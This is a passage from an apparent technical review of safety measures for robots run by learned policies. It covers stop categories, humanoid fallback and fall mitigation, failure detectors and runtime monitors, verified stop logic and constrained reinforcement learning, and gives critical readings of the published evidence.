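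Processing the camera images also added a median delay of 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, and the researchers leave guaranteed response times for future work. In the earlier example, an extra 66 milliseconds would add 17 centimetres to the separation distance. When an image or movement differs too much from the training data, the system keeps using its previous prediction for a while instead of stopping at once. On the recorded movements, this lowered the share of invalid predictions from 31% to 25%, but the 99.99% figure doesn't cover reused predictions.

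In a larger trial, reported in *Text2Interaction* (2024), 18 participants watched a demonstration of a safety shield and then took a screwdriver from a Franka arm. Nearly all preferred a version of the robot that adapted its movements to people's preferences. Their answers show that people can be comfortable working with a shielded robot, which matters for adoption, but are not evidence that the shield prevents injuries.

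### Robots that walk

Separation monitoring is harder on a humanoid. *SHIELD* (2025) describes a different safeguard, a filter based on control barrier functions, on a Unitree G1 that walked under a learned controller. An operator either steered the robot directly toward people or let it stand until somebody stepped inside its safety boundary. The filter wasn't a safety-rated separation function, but it changed the walking speed and direction to keep the robot away from people, so the robot could move away as well as stop.

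Reachability shields for arms rely on a stopped arm being safe. A humanoid has to keep balancing when it stands still, and cutting power to its motors can make it fall on someone nearby. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore try to predict when a G1 humanoid is about to reach a state from which its fallback controller can't prevent a fall. For such a robot, the shield's inductive safety argument has to end in a stable posture, and somebody has to show that the robot can reach one from wherever it is. The separation distance also has to allow for a fall, since a toppling robot can hit someone about as far away as the robot is tall.

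## Bringing a robot safely to a stop

Separation monitoring, reachability shields and collision detectors usually protect people by making the robot stop. Stopping is a well-established function with a certified failure rate on an arm bolted to a bench, but a walking robot has to perform a manoeuvre to stop, and that manoeuvre can fail.

### Stopping an arm

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts both automatic protective stops and manual emergency stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* describes how a large maker of robot arms uses them:

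| Category | What the arm does | Motor power | When it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brakes at once, without control | Cut immediately | Faults and exceeded safety limits |
| 1 | Makes a controlled stop | Cut once the arm is still | Emergency stop, and some faults |
| 2 | Makes a controlled stop and holds its position | Stays on | Protective stop |

In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. The difference matters for a reachability shield because its proof covers only the particular braking path it checked. A category 2 stop is the most convenient in daily work because the arm can restart without powering up again, but the safety system has to keep checking that the arm is standing still. None of the three stops releases a hand that the arm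 has already trapped.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping halfway through a task can also be dangerous. An arm might be holding a hot or heavy part over somebody's workplace. Gill-Lakhowal recommends picking random points in the robot's task, withdrawing its permission to act at those points, and comparing what it does with an approved plan for stopping.

Safety engineers like cutting power because the parts that do it are simple. A contactor is a heavy electrical switch, and a safety circuit normally has two in series, so that one can still cut the power if the other sticks. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design in which the pair has a dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 690 million hours. The rate for the whole chain, from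 the button through the safety controller to the contactors, is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is low enough for performance level e, the highest.

### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

A walking humanoid falls if its contactors open and cut power to the motors. Its safe resting state, or minimum-risk condition, is therefore normally a balanced stand, and a fallback controller has to bring it there with the motors running. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. A stopped arm stays stopped if its computer crashes, but a humanoid needs working sensors, software and motors for as long as it stands.

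To find out how much of a humanoid's stop existing methods could certify, researchers built a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell around a Unitree G1 that moved small cubes between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed it or pressed the emergency button, a safety controller sent a stop command over a wireless link to a program on the robot, which commanded the walking policy to halt and stand. Engineers can evaluate everything up to the wireless link by the usual standards. But the robot's computer isn't safety-rated, and neither its walking policy nor the connection between the two has a known failure rate. The researchers conclude that claiming level e or SIL 3 for the whole humanoid would be "unsupportable".

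The robot's braking accounted for most of the stopping time. Detecting the person, processing the signal and sending the command took at most about 0.1 seconds, and the robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, including the normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the wireless link fails, the robot keeps moving until a watchdog timer runs out, which can take 192 milliseconds and raises the total to about 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 2 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may also be moving toward the person.

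Braking too hard can make a legged robot fall, because a sudden halt can push it beyond what its balance controller can correct. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. The separation distance therefore has to allow for a command that arrives at the worst moment in the gait.

So far, Ding and colleagues have reported hardware results only for the loss of communication, not for how reliably the robot stops when someone enters the cell or presses the button. They interrupted the link in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, three times each. The G1 came to a balanced stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials, but twelve successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

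They tentatively compare the humanoid's stop to category 1, but by the definitions above it looks more like category 2, because power has to stay on after the robot is still. More importantly, all three categories assume a machine that can be brought to rest once and left there.

### From which states can the robot stop?

An emergency can occur at any moment, including when the robot is leaning over a table or has one foot off the ground. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, asked from which states a G1 could stop safely, and trained a neural network to recognise them. For a state *x*, they define a probability:

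V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches the minimum-risk condition within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way, if the fallback controller takes over in state *x*)

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a threshold α. The definition depends on the fallback controller, so a better controller makes more states stoppable. In this study, the minimum-risk condition was an upright stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a preset posture. The fallback controller had learned to reach that stance from many starting positions, but it had no information about objects around the robot.

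Nobody can test thousands of emergency stops on a real humanoid, because the failures would wreck it. Sun and colleagues instead recorded the real G1 as it picked an object off a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They then loaded the recorded states into a simulator, started the fallback controller from each one, and labelled the state safe or unsafe according to what happened. Each label is binary, but a network trained on many of them with the standard cross-entropy loss learns to output approximately the probability V.

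Most states in a routine task are easy to classify, so labelling them all wastes computing time. The team's method, called PRISM, looks for the difficult ones:

1. Record three runs of the task, label states at regular intervals, and train a first network.
2. Measure the network's errors on a fixed set of labelled states, and mark the region where they are largest. These states tend to lie near the boundary between stoppable and unstoppable.
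3. Record three more runs, and sample states densely where a run passes through that region and sparsely elsewhere.
4. Label the new states, retrain the network, and repeat.

In a simulated test, PRISM correctly classified 87.9% of unsafe states after training on 7,339 labelled states from 54 runs. Regular sampling of the same runs reached 89.2% but required 12,564 labelled states. PRISM therefore reduced labelling by about 40%, with slightly lower accuracy.

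For the real robot, the researchers tested the network on five recorded runs that they had kept out of training:

| Sampling | Training runs | Labelled states | Safe states correct | Unsafe states correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Regular | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |

The PRISM network detected 94.1% of unsafe states, missing about one in 17, and raised a false alarm in three out of ten safe states. It detected less than one percentage point more of the unsafe states than regular sampling of the same 33 runs, a difference that means little with five test runs. The labels for these runs also seem to have come from simulated replays, as they did in training. If so, the 94.1% measures how well the network predicts the simulator's labels for real postures, and no one has checked those labels against real emergency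 stops.

In the study's training data, 35% of the states sampled at regular intervals from the 33 real runs were unsafe. According to the simulator, pressing the stop button at a random moment in this task would have led to a collision or a fall about a third of the time. The risk was concentrated in the moments when the robot was picking up or putting down the object. In most of the failures, its legs stayed still and its upper body hit something while moving to the preset posture. A fallback controller given the conveyor's location might avoid many of these collisions, and could improve safety more than a better predictor would.

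Because so many failures were of this one kind, the network may have learned little about falling. When Sun and colleagues made the simulated floor grippier, its accuracy on unsafe states dropped from 88.8% to 74.7%, while changes to joint damping and motor settings made almost no difference. Feet that would have slipped a little now stuck, and the robot tipped over them. The published percentages work out to about 2,570 unsafe states before the change in friction and 3,080 after it, in test sets of similar size. The network recognised about 2,280 of them before and 2,300 after, so it apparently missed nearly all of the additional failures. A robot that walks from polished concrete onto a rubber mat could have the same problem.

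Sun and colleagues suggest that the network could also trigger stops itself, before the robot gets into a state from which it can't stop safely. They leave this to future work, and it may be difficult despite the network's accuracy. Triggering a stop is only useful while the fallback controller can still succeed. In this task, however, the same state nearly always led to the same outcome, so the probability of a safe stop drops from almost one to almost zero with little in between. By the time the network correctly classifies a state as unsafe, the stop it triggers will probably fail. The researchers propose a second recovery policy that would first guide the robot back to a state from which it can stop safely, for example by withdrawing its arm.

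### Does 99% accuracy meet SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues also claim that their monitor can meet SIL 2, one of the usual ratings for robot safeguards. They argue that SIL 2 requires a reliability above 99%, and that the monitor correctly classifies more than 99% of unsafe states if the threshold is strict enough.

The number comes from simulation at a single threshold, 0.47, where the network correctly classified 99.38% of unsafe states but only 62.05% of safe ones. It would therefore raise a false alarm in 38% of the states from which the robot could stop safely. At 0.53, it correctly classified about 94% of both safe and unsafe states. On recordings from the real robot, the network never reached 99% on unsafe states, and on a grippier floor it fell far short of 99% even in simulation.

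Even an accurate 99.38% wouldn't show that the monitor meets SIL 2 of IEC 61508. The 99% criterion probably comes from the standard's scale for safety functions that are needed no more than about once a year, where SIL 2 means failing on fewer than one demand in a hundred. A humanoid's monitor works all the time, and for such functions SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the robot entered an unstoppable state once a minute and the monitor missed 0.62% of these entries, it would miss one every 2.7 hours, which is several hundred thousand times too often. The true rate could be lower because the network would get several chances to detect each dangerous approach. But its errors on neighbouring states probably coincide, and a test that scores single states can't measure that rate.

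The standard also sets requirements for software development and self-tests, and the study addresses neither. Three of its authors, with a fourth colleague, have since taken a more cautious position in the Siemens work-cell paper, which describes the monitor as giving a probabilistic confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee. The SIL 2 claim should be disregarded, although the monitor may still be useful as an extra, unrated layer.

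### Recovery controllers during training

A fallback controller can also hand control back once the danger has passed, which makes it possible to train policies on real hardware with few falls. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes an early demonstration at Google with a four-legged robot. One policy learned the task, and a second had been trained beforehand to regain balance. This recovery policy took over when the robot entered a state close to a fall, such as when its body was low or strongly tilted. A simple model of the robot's dynamics then predicted its future states, and the learning policy got control back only if all of them were safe.

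The robot learned an energy-saving gait and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling. While it learned the energy-saving gait, use of the recovery policy dropped from 20% to almost nothing, so the learner itself had become safer. Balancing on two diagonal legs was much harder. The robot fell four times, even though its policy had already trained in simulation, and use of the recovery policy only dropped from 82.5% to 67.5%. Yang doesn't report the number of attempts, so the failure rate is unknown. The team had also tuned the set of states that trigger the recovery policy by running a random policy on the real robot, and Yang doesn't say whether the robot fell during that stage.

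Recovery policies also have to learn from falls, and *SafeExplorer* (2026), which describes a successor method, counts the falls that happen during that learning. The learning took 3 to 10 million steps, depending on the robot, and one of the resulting policies was unreliable. *SafeExplorer* recommends testing a recovery policy before use by starting it from states that would otherwise lead to a fall and counting how often it prevents one. In a test with a simulated two-legged walker, this catch rate predicted how well the policy would work during training, but the reward from its own training did not. The same test would suit a humanoid's emergency stop, because a fallback controller may work reliably when the robot is standing steadily and still fail from the postures the robot is in when people press the button.

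### Falling with less damage

When a fall is unavoidable, the robot can only try to land well. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines two networks on a G1. A small one checks the robot's tilt and joint movements 50 times a second to predict falls. When it detects one, a second policy, trained to minimize damage from the landing, takes over. The training reward penalizes contact with the head or hands a thousand times as heavily as contact with the shoulders or shins, and penalizes contact with the torso, thighs and elbows even less.

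In simulation, the predictor warned of a fall 0.41 seconds ahead on average, which is long enough for the robot to turn its torso but hardly long enough for a bystander to step away. It wrongly predicted a fall in 0.06% of stable states, which would mean about 100 false alarms an hour at 50 checks a second. The simulated robots were being pushed and tripped, so ordinary walking should cause fewer, and there were no false alarms when the researchers gently pushed the real robot. Still, a false alarm can put a robot on the floor when it would have stayed upright, so the false alarm rate in long-term use is important.

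Meng and colleagues compared the landing policy with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. In damping mode, the joints stop holding a position and only resist movement.

| Response to the fall | Peak contact force (N) | Peak joint torque (N·m) | Peak impulse (N·s) | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking policy | 4,036 | 613 | 426 | 99% |
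| Hold an upright pose | 3,132 | 402 | 260 | 82% |
| Damping mode | 3,138 | 304 | 220 | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 | 132 | 181 | 0.7% |

The paper's headline figure is a 68.3% cut in peak contact force with the landing policy, measured against a walking policy that stays active during the fall. The cut is 59% when measured against damping mode, which an engineer would be more likely to use.

On the real G1, the researchers measured only impulse, which is force multiplied by time, so the much larger cuts in contact force and joint torque are simulated results. SafeFall lowered the peak impulse over 100 milliseconds from 367.1 to 286.1 newton-seconds compared with damping mode, a reduction of 22%. This agrees fairly well with the 18% reduction in simulation, although the simulated figure covers a single time step. The motion-capture estimates may be too high for both responses, because 286 newton-seconds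 would be enough to stop the G1, which weighs about 35 kilograms, at 8 metres a second, about twice as fast as its body can fall from a stand. The percentage is therefore more informative than either value.

Videos of the real falls show the G1 bracing itself with its elbows and turning its hands away from the floor. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy that learned to use the arms in a similar way, forming a triangle that spreads the load over several joints. SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, but many of the worst falls happen on stairs and ledges. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) addresses varied terrain with a single policy that uses vision to soften the fall and to stand up again.

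Unlike a landing policy, padding needs neither power nor a working computer, so it also helps when the emergency stop cuts the power. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the PM01, a 42-kilogram humanoid, with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens within a millisecond of an impact. They simulated 1,300 falls caused by pushes, power loss, obstacles and slips to decide where to put the material and how thick to make it.

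Without the pads, the real robot suffered cracked housings, damaged circuit boards or jammed motors after one or two dynamic falls. With them, it fell and got up more than thirty times in a row without visible damage, and it survived losing power in the middle of a front flip. The median impact pressure, measured with pressure-sensitive film on the robot's surface, fell from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals. This is the strongest evidence for any fall safeguard here, because the researchers compared real falls with and without the pads and examined the actual damage. They also trained a policy that makes the robot land on its padded knees, but they don't report the policy's effect separately from that of the pads.

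The pads' benefit to people is much less certain. When the robot's arm hit a punching bag, they cut the highest pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. That is still 800 newtons per square centimetre, about four times the average pain threshold that Park and colleagues found on the back of the hand. The comparison is rough, because the film records brief peaks in very small spots, while the volunteers felt a slowly increasing pressure. But the total energy of a fall also casts doubt on the benefit. A 42-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by half a metre releases about 206 joules. The limit for blunt contact with the chest is 1.6 joules, so absorbing even a hundredth of the fall's energy would exceed it.

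## Deciding when a learned policy must be stopped

A stop protects people only if something triggers it in time. The trigger is a separate safeguard that can fail even when the brakes work, for example because a camera misses the person or the supervisor is looking away. Apart from the distance triggers used in separation monitoring, there are four main kinds. A fixed limit triggers a stop when a measured quantity, such as position, speed or force, passes a set value. A learned failure detector is a program trained to recognise when a policy is going wrong. A statistical monitor adds up small signs of trouble and triggers a stop when they are unlikely to be due to chance. The fourth kind is a person who watches the robot and can press a stop button.

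### Missed alarms, false alarms and delay

A missed alarm is a dangerous event that the trigger doesn't catch in time. A false alarm is an alarm that goes off when nothing is wrong. Detection delay is the time from the start of the problem to the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed alarms and delay but causes more false alarms.

Even a low false-alarm rate can make a robot unusable. If a monitor checks the robot 30 times a second and one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the 864,000 checks in an eight-hour shift will produce about 86 false alarms. If each one stopped the robot, it would stop every five and a half minutes on average. Consecutive checks cover nearly the same scene, so the alarms would probably come in bursts and cause fewer separate stops. Still, keeping the expected number to one false alarm per shift requires a rate close to one in a million checks. Operators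 who face a needless stop every few minutes may switch the monitor off, so false alarms can reduce safety as well as output.

Researchers often count false alarms per run of a task instead of per check. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a way to set the threshold on that basis. The detector scores 19 successful runs, and the highest score becomes the threshold. If the next successful run is like the other 19, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the twenty, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This is another use of conformal prediction, the method used to size the spheres in the camera-based shield. With one-minute runs, a 5% rate still means 24 false alarms in an eight-hour shift.

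The 5% also holds only while conditions stay the same. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this by training and calibrating detectors on deliberately altered scenes. In simulations with the π0 policy, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that a single threshold for the whole run worked noticeably worse than one that changed during the run.

Published detection times can be misleading because most are measured from the start of the run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every run has a perfect detection time but is useless. For safety, the delay after the problem begins matters more. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares alarms with the moment when annotators judged that each failure began. That moment can be hard to define, since a policy may drop an object, pick it up again and succeed.

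### Fixed limits on unattended robots

A fixed limit is the simplest trigger for a stop. It needs no training data, and if the controller checks it 100 times a second, it adds at most about 10 milliseconds of delay. But it covers only the quantity it applies to. A robot that moves a knife toward someone's hand at a permitted speed, inside its permitted workspace, doesn't trip a speed or workspace limit.

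*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) relied on such limits to run eight real two-arm stations without human supervision. AI coding agents first built each task's safety limits, success checks and reset procedure with human feedback. With these fixed, the agents wrote training programs, ran the resulting policies on the robots and revised the programs according to the results. If a robot left its permitted range of positions or movements, the attempt ended as a failure and the station reset itself. The gripper's closing force was also capped, so a bad grasp stalled the gripper instead of breaking something.

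The robots learned to insert pins and push blocks in sessions lasting about 40 minutes to five hours. This shows that fixed limits can support unattended training, but Xiao and colleagues don't report how often the limits ended an attempt, or what happened without them. The limits were mainly meant to protect equipment. After a violation, the arms start moving again on their own to reset the task, which could injure someone who has just reached in to see what went wrong.

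### Turning written rules into triggers

Some dangers depend on what the robot is handling. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate written laboratory rules into checks that a program can run. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite becomes a record of the two substances, the actions covered (pouring, transferring and mixing), the forbidden condition and the response. Before each action, the program compares the policy's command with the state of the laboratory, then allows, changes or blocks the command.

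All the tests took place in a simulator. According to the abstract, LabGuard cuts unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%, but both figures come from robots with monitors. The higher figure is for rules translated by a language model without special training, and the lower one is for rules translated by LabGuard's full translator. The difference therefore measures the benefit of better translation, not how much safer a monitor makes a robot.

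A smaller test does include that comparison, using a simulated pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. With the full system, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt and the success rate rose from 10% to 40%. The success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests only about ten attempts per version. The component that enforces limits on workspace, joints and speed cut violations to 0.9 on its own, so most of the reduction in violations didn't require any chemistry.

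Yang and colleagues also replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios. The monitors caught 41 of the unsafe ones and raised seven false alarms. With perfectly translated rules, they would have caught 54. The other 16 involved hazards for which LabGuard has no check, such as reactions that produce heat. The results would probably be worse on a real bench, because the simulator gives the monitor the contents of every container, while a camera can't distinguish hydrochloric acid from water.

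### Detecting that a policy is failing

Failure detectors for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, try to catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for. The most extensive recent hardware test is by Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*. They used two policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy and task. Their detector combines two signals:

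- **Unfamiliar features:** The detector measures how far the network's internal values are from those it produced on the training data. A large distance suggests that the robot is in a situation the training didn't cover.
- **Inconsistent plans:** Like π0, both policies plan more actions than the robot carries out, so successive plans overlap. If they keep disagreeing about the same moments, the policy is probably failing.

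The detector raises an alarm if either signal passes its threshold. It adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each prediction, so it can run on a working robot.

Seligmann and colleagues summarise the detector's accuracy with a score that combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of failures caught. A perfect detector scores 1. Scores ranged from 1.00 for X-VLA on a kitchen task to 0.63 for π0.5 on a task with cups, and were higher for X-VLA on all six tasks. The score tends to rise with the share of runs that fail, so the detector may not explain all of the difference between the policies. Even so, a detector that works well with one policy may not work equally well with another.

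The method can miss a policy that consistently does the wrong thing, such as one that doesn't follow its instruction or stops. Seligmann and colleagues say the method is not enough on its own for robots around people.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler detector. It estimates how much of the task remains from a weighted sum of π0.5's internal values, and raises an alarm when progress falls too far behind that of a typical successful run. The researchers tested it on 120 runs of a real Franka arm, half of them failures. Their score is the chance that a random moment after a failure is rated more suspicious than a random moment of normal operation, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. The paper gives an average of 0.78, while the six task scores average 0.72, perhaps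 because the paper pools the tasks. When the researchers left some tasks out of training, including pouring coffee beans, the score for that task rose to 0.84. With only 20 runs per task, the individual scores are too unstable to rely on.

In simulation, the detector caught 19% of failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end, with false alarms in 5% of successful runs. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of its one-minute runs. In a shift of 480 runs, the detector would catch about six of the ten failures and raise about 24 false alarms, so about four out of five alarms would be false.

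*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the delay by judging actions before the robot carries them out. One network estimates the risk from the current camera images, and another predicts how the proposed actions will change that risk. In simulation with a policy called OpenVLA, adding the prediction moved the average alarm from 45% of the way through a failed run to 33%, counting missed failures as detected at the end of the run. It also improved accuracy slightly.

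These detectors learn to recognise task failure, which is not the same as danger. Spilling coffee beans counts as a failure, but a robot that hits somebody's hand and then finishes its job counts as a success. In both hardware tests, the researchers scored the alarms without letting them stop the robot. The tests therefore provide useful evidence about reliability but almost none about injuries.

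### Accumulating evidence against a safety certificate

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, designed a trigger whose false-alarm rate has a mathematical bound, however long a run lasts. It checks a barrier certificate, a function *B* of the robot's state that is related to control barrier functions but doesn't correct commands. If *B* is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside a chosen safe set, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most the value of *B* at the start. For example, a robot that starts where *B* is 0.05 then has at most a 5% chance of leaving.

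When a neural network learns *B* from data, the condition about averages may be false, or may become false when a motor wears out. The monitor tests it by betting against it. It starts each run with a stake *M* of 1 and updates the stake at every step:

M_new = M_old × (1 + λ (B_new − B_old))

The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier steps. It is larger when *B* has recently been rising steadily, and zero when *B* has been falling. It never exceeds 1/*B*, so the stake, *M*, can't become negative. The monitor raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate, so for a rate of 10% the stake has to grow tenfold.

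If the certificate is correct, *B* doesn't rise on average, so no betting rule can make the stake grow on average. Even if a gambler quits as soon as the stake reaches 10, the average final stake can't exceed the starting stake of 1. If more than 10% of runs reached 10, the average would be above 1, because no run can end below zero to offset them. So when the certificate is correct, at most 10% of runs can trigger an alarm. This limit holds for any number of steps, so the monitor can check continuously without weakening its guarantee.

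The guarantee has two limits. The first is that it applies to each run separately, because the stake returns to 1 at the start of the next. Over a shift of 480 runs, a 10% rate permits 48 false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the shift below 10% would mean raising each run's threshold from 10 to 4,800, which would delay detection. The second, more fundamental limit is that the guarantee counts an alarm as false only if the certificate is correct, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their training method doesn't necessarily produce a correct one. If *B* is wrong even for a healthy robot, the theorem doesn't limit how often that robot stops.

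### What the monitor caught and missed

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor with π0.5 only in simulation, on three tasks in LIBERO. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the robot's movement commands by 90 or 180 degrees, or pushing its hand with a constant force of 25 newtons. The safe set was a box around the workspace. The arm left the box in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop, and in 19 when an alarm locked its joints.

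The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without a fault, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% per run. In the faulty runs it raised 137 alarms, at least 54 of them in runs where the arm would have stayed in the box anyway. The robot finished its task in 10 faulty runs with the stop and 12 without it. The difference was small because the faults had already made most runs fail.

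The figure of 19 comes from the most sensitive of three settings, which starts with a low alarm threshold and raises it during the run. That setting gives up the 10% bound:

| Alarm threshold | Bound on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the box |
|---|---|---|
| Low at first, then rising | 27% | 19 of 180 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| High at first, then falling | 10% | 65 of 180 |

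The monitor therefore missed at least twice as many exits when the 10% guarantee was kept. No setting caused an alarm in the 30 fault-free runs, so the sensitive one seems the better choice here, but only those runs, not the theorem, support its low false-alarm rate.

In most of the missed cases, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds at 20 steps a second. This happened mainly when the 25-newton force acted during a drawer task, or when the researchers rotated the commands by 137 or 180 degrees during a task with a bowl. The monitor can't bet until it has recorded a rise in *B*, and its stake must then grow about fourfold at that stage of the run. In other runs of the bowl task with the same rotations, collected to repair the policy, the alarm came after 23 to 38 steps, within moments of the exit. A monitor that waits for evidence to accumulate is poorly suited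 to sudden faults, so it needs a faster trigger beside it.

A fixed limit might have been enough for this hazard. A program could stop the arm whenever it came within a few centimetres of the edge of the box, provided the arm could brake in that distance. Cao and colleagues don't compare their method with such a limit. Their method would be more valuable for hazards without such an obvious boundary, but it was easier to apply in the simulator, which supplied 134 exact values, including the positions of all the objects. A real robot would have to estimate many of these values from camera images.

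### Stop logic proved correct by machine

The program that turns sensor readings into a decision to stop can also contain mistakes. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote such a program in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The program takes the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed, the contact force and a few other readings, and assigns one of four risk levels:

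| Risk level | Typical cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All readings within limits | Continue |
| Warning | Person fairly close, or robot too fast | Slow down |
| Danger | Person too close, or force too high | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

The proof assistant Lean checked proofs that the program always chooses a response its policy permits, lets the robot continue at full speed only when the assessed risk is "safe", and never intervenes more severely than the policy requires. The proofs cover every combination of readings and settings, which testing could not do. They also apply to the program that actually runs, so no errors can arise from translating a verified design into other code.

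However, the proofs cover only how the program chooses a response from the readings. If a camera fails to detect a person, the readings show nobody there and, if speed and force are normal, the program lets the robot continue, which is the correct response to those readings. The proofs also don't cover how old the readings are or how long the robot takes to brake. The program judges each set of readings separately and uses fixed distances, so the user has to choose distances large enough for the robot's top speed.

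The proofs also cannot show that the risk model is right. Users choose the thresholds, and every theorem would still hold if they set the stopping distance to 1 centimetre. Rashid ran the program on seven written scenarios, without a robot or live sensors. The work provides excellent evidence that the decision logic follows its specification, but no evidence yet that a robot using that logic is safer.

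### A person with a button

A human supervisor can recognise problems that the automatic detectors miss, such as a policy that carries out the wrong instruction with high confidence. The main weakness is delay. If a supervisor takes one second to notice a problem and press the stop button, an arm moving at half a metre a second travels 50 centimetres before it begins to brake. In the work cell at Siemens, a humanoid could need about another second to come to rest. The button can therefore prevent a collision only if the supervisor anticipates the collision.

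Supervisors are more useful when trouble develops slowly. In Cao and colleagues' simulation, when the most sensitive setting signalled an exit in advance, the alarm came at least 2.6 seconds before the exit in half the cases. An attentive person could press a button in that time, but an automatic stop would be faster and wouldn't depend on anyone's attention.

Seligmann and colleagues suggest that their detector could call a human operator to take over. The operator's delay would add to the detector's, and if most alarms are false, the operator may become slower to respond to the real ones. Neither their study nor Bhardwaj and colleagues' compares its methods with a human supervisor, so there is no direct evidence on whether people would catch these failures sooner.

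## Policies trained under constraints

Constrained training sets limits on quantities such as excess torque to try to prevent a policy from learning dangerous behavior. Monitors and stop buttons deal with dangerous behavior the policy has already learned. How much protection constrained training gives depends on what counts as respecting a limit.

### A limit on an average

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected sum of rewards over an episode. A constrained Markov decision process, the standard way to state the constrained problem, also gives each step a cost. The cost might be 1 whenever a joint exceeds its torque limit and 0 otherwise. The designer then puts a limit *d* on the expected sum of costs:

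maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step *t*, and E is the average over many episodes. The discount γ, often 0.99, makes later steps count for less. A robot can have several costs, each with its own limit.

Because the limit applies to an average, it doesn't hold at every instant. Suppose a cost of 1 represents one serious violation, such as crushing someone's hand, and the designer allows an average cost of 0.1 per episode. Ignoring the discount, a policy meets this limit if it does no harm in nine of every ten episodes and commits one serious violation in the other. With one-minute episodes, that is 48 serious violations in an eight-hour shift.

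The discount loosens the limit further. At 50 steps a second, a violation six seconds into the episode counts for only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A policy could commit two such violations in every episode and stay just under the limit of 0.1.

Setting the limit to zero would solve this in theory, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if every cost is zero. But the average covers only the situations that come up in training, and training rarely reduces the cost to zero.

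Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a cumulative budget suits quantities such as fuel or total exposure. A robot that saves fuel in the morning can use it in the afternoon. Contact force is different, because gentle contacts don't make up for one that crushes a person's hand.

### Lagrangian methods and CPO

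Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a price λ on cost. The program trains the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost, and after each round it adjusts the price:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α (average cost − d))

The penalty for violations rises when their measured average is above the limit and falls when it is below. With a step size α of 0.05, a limit of 0.2 and a measured average of 0.6, the penalty rises by 0.02 per update. The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, but it rises only after violations have occurred, and training can become unstable.

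Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), applies the limit at each update instead. The program uses recent runs of the current policy to estimate how a small change to the network would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost under the limit and the new policy's behaviour close to the old one's. The behaviour must stay close because the estimates are reliable only for similar policies.

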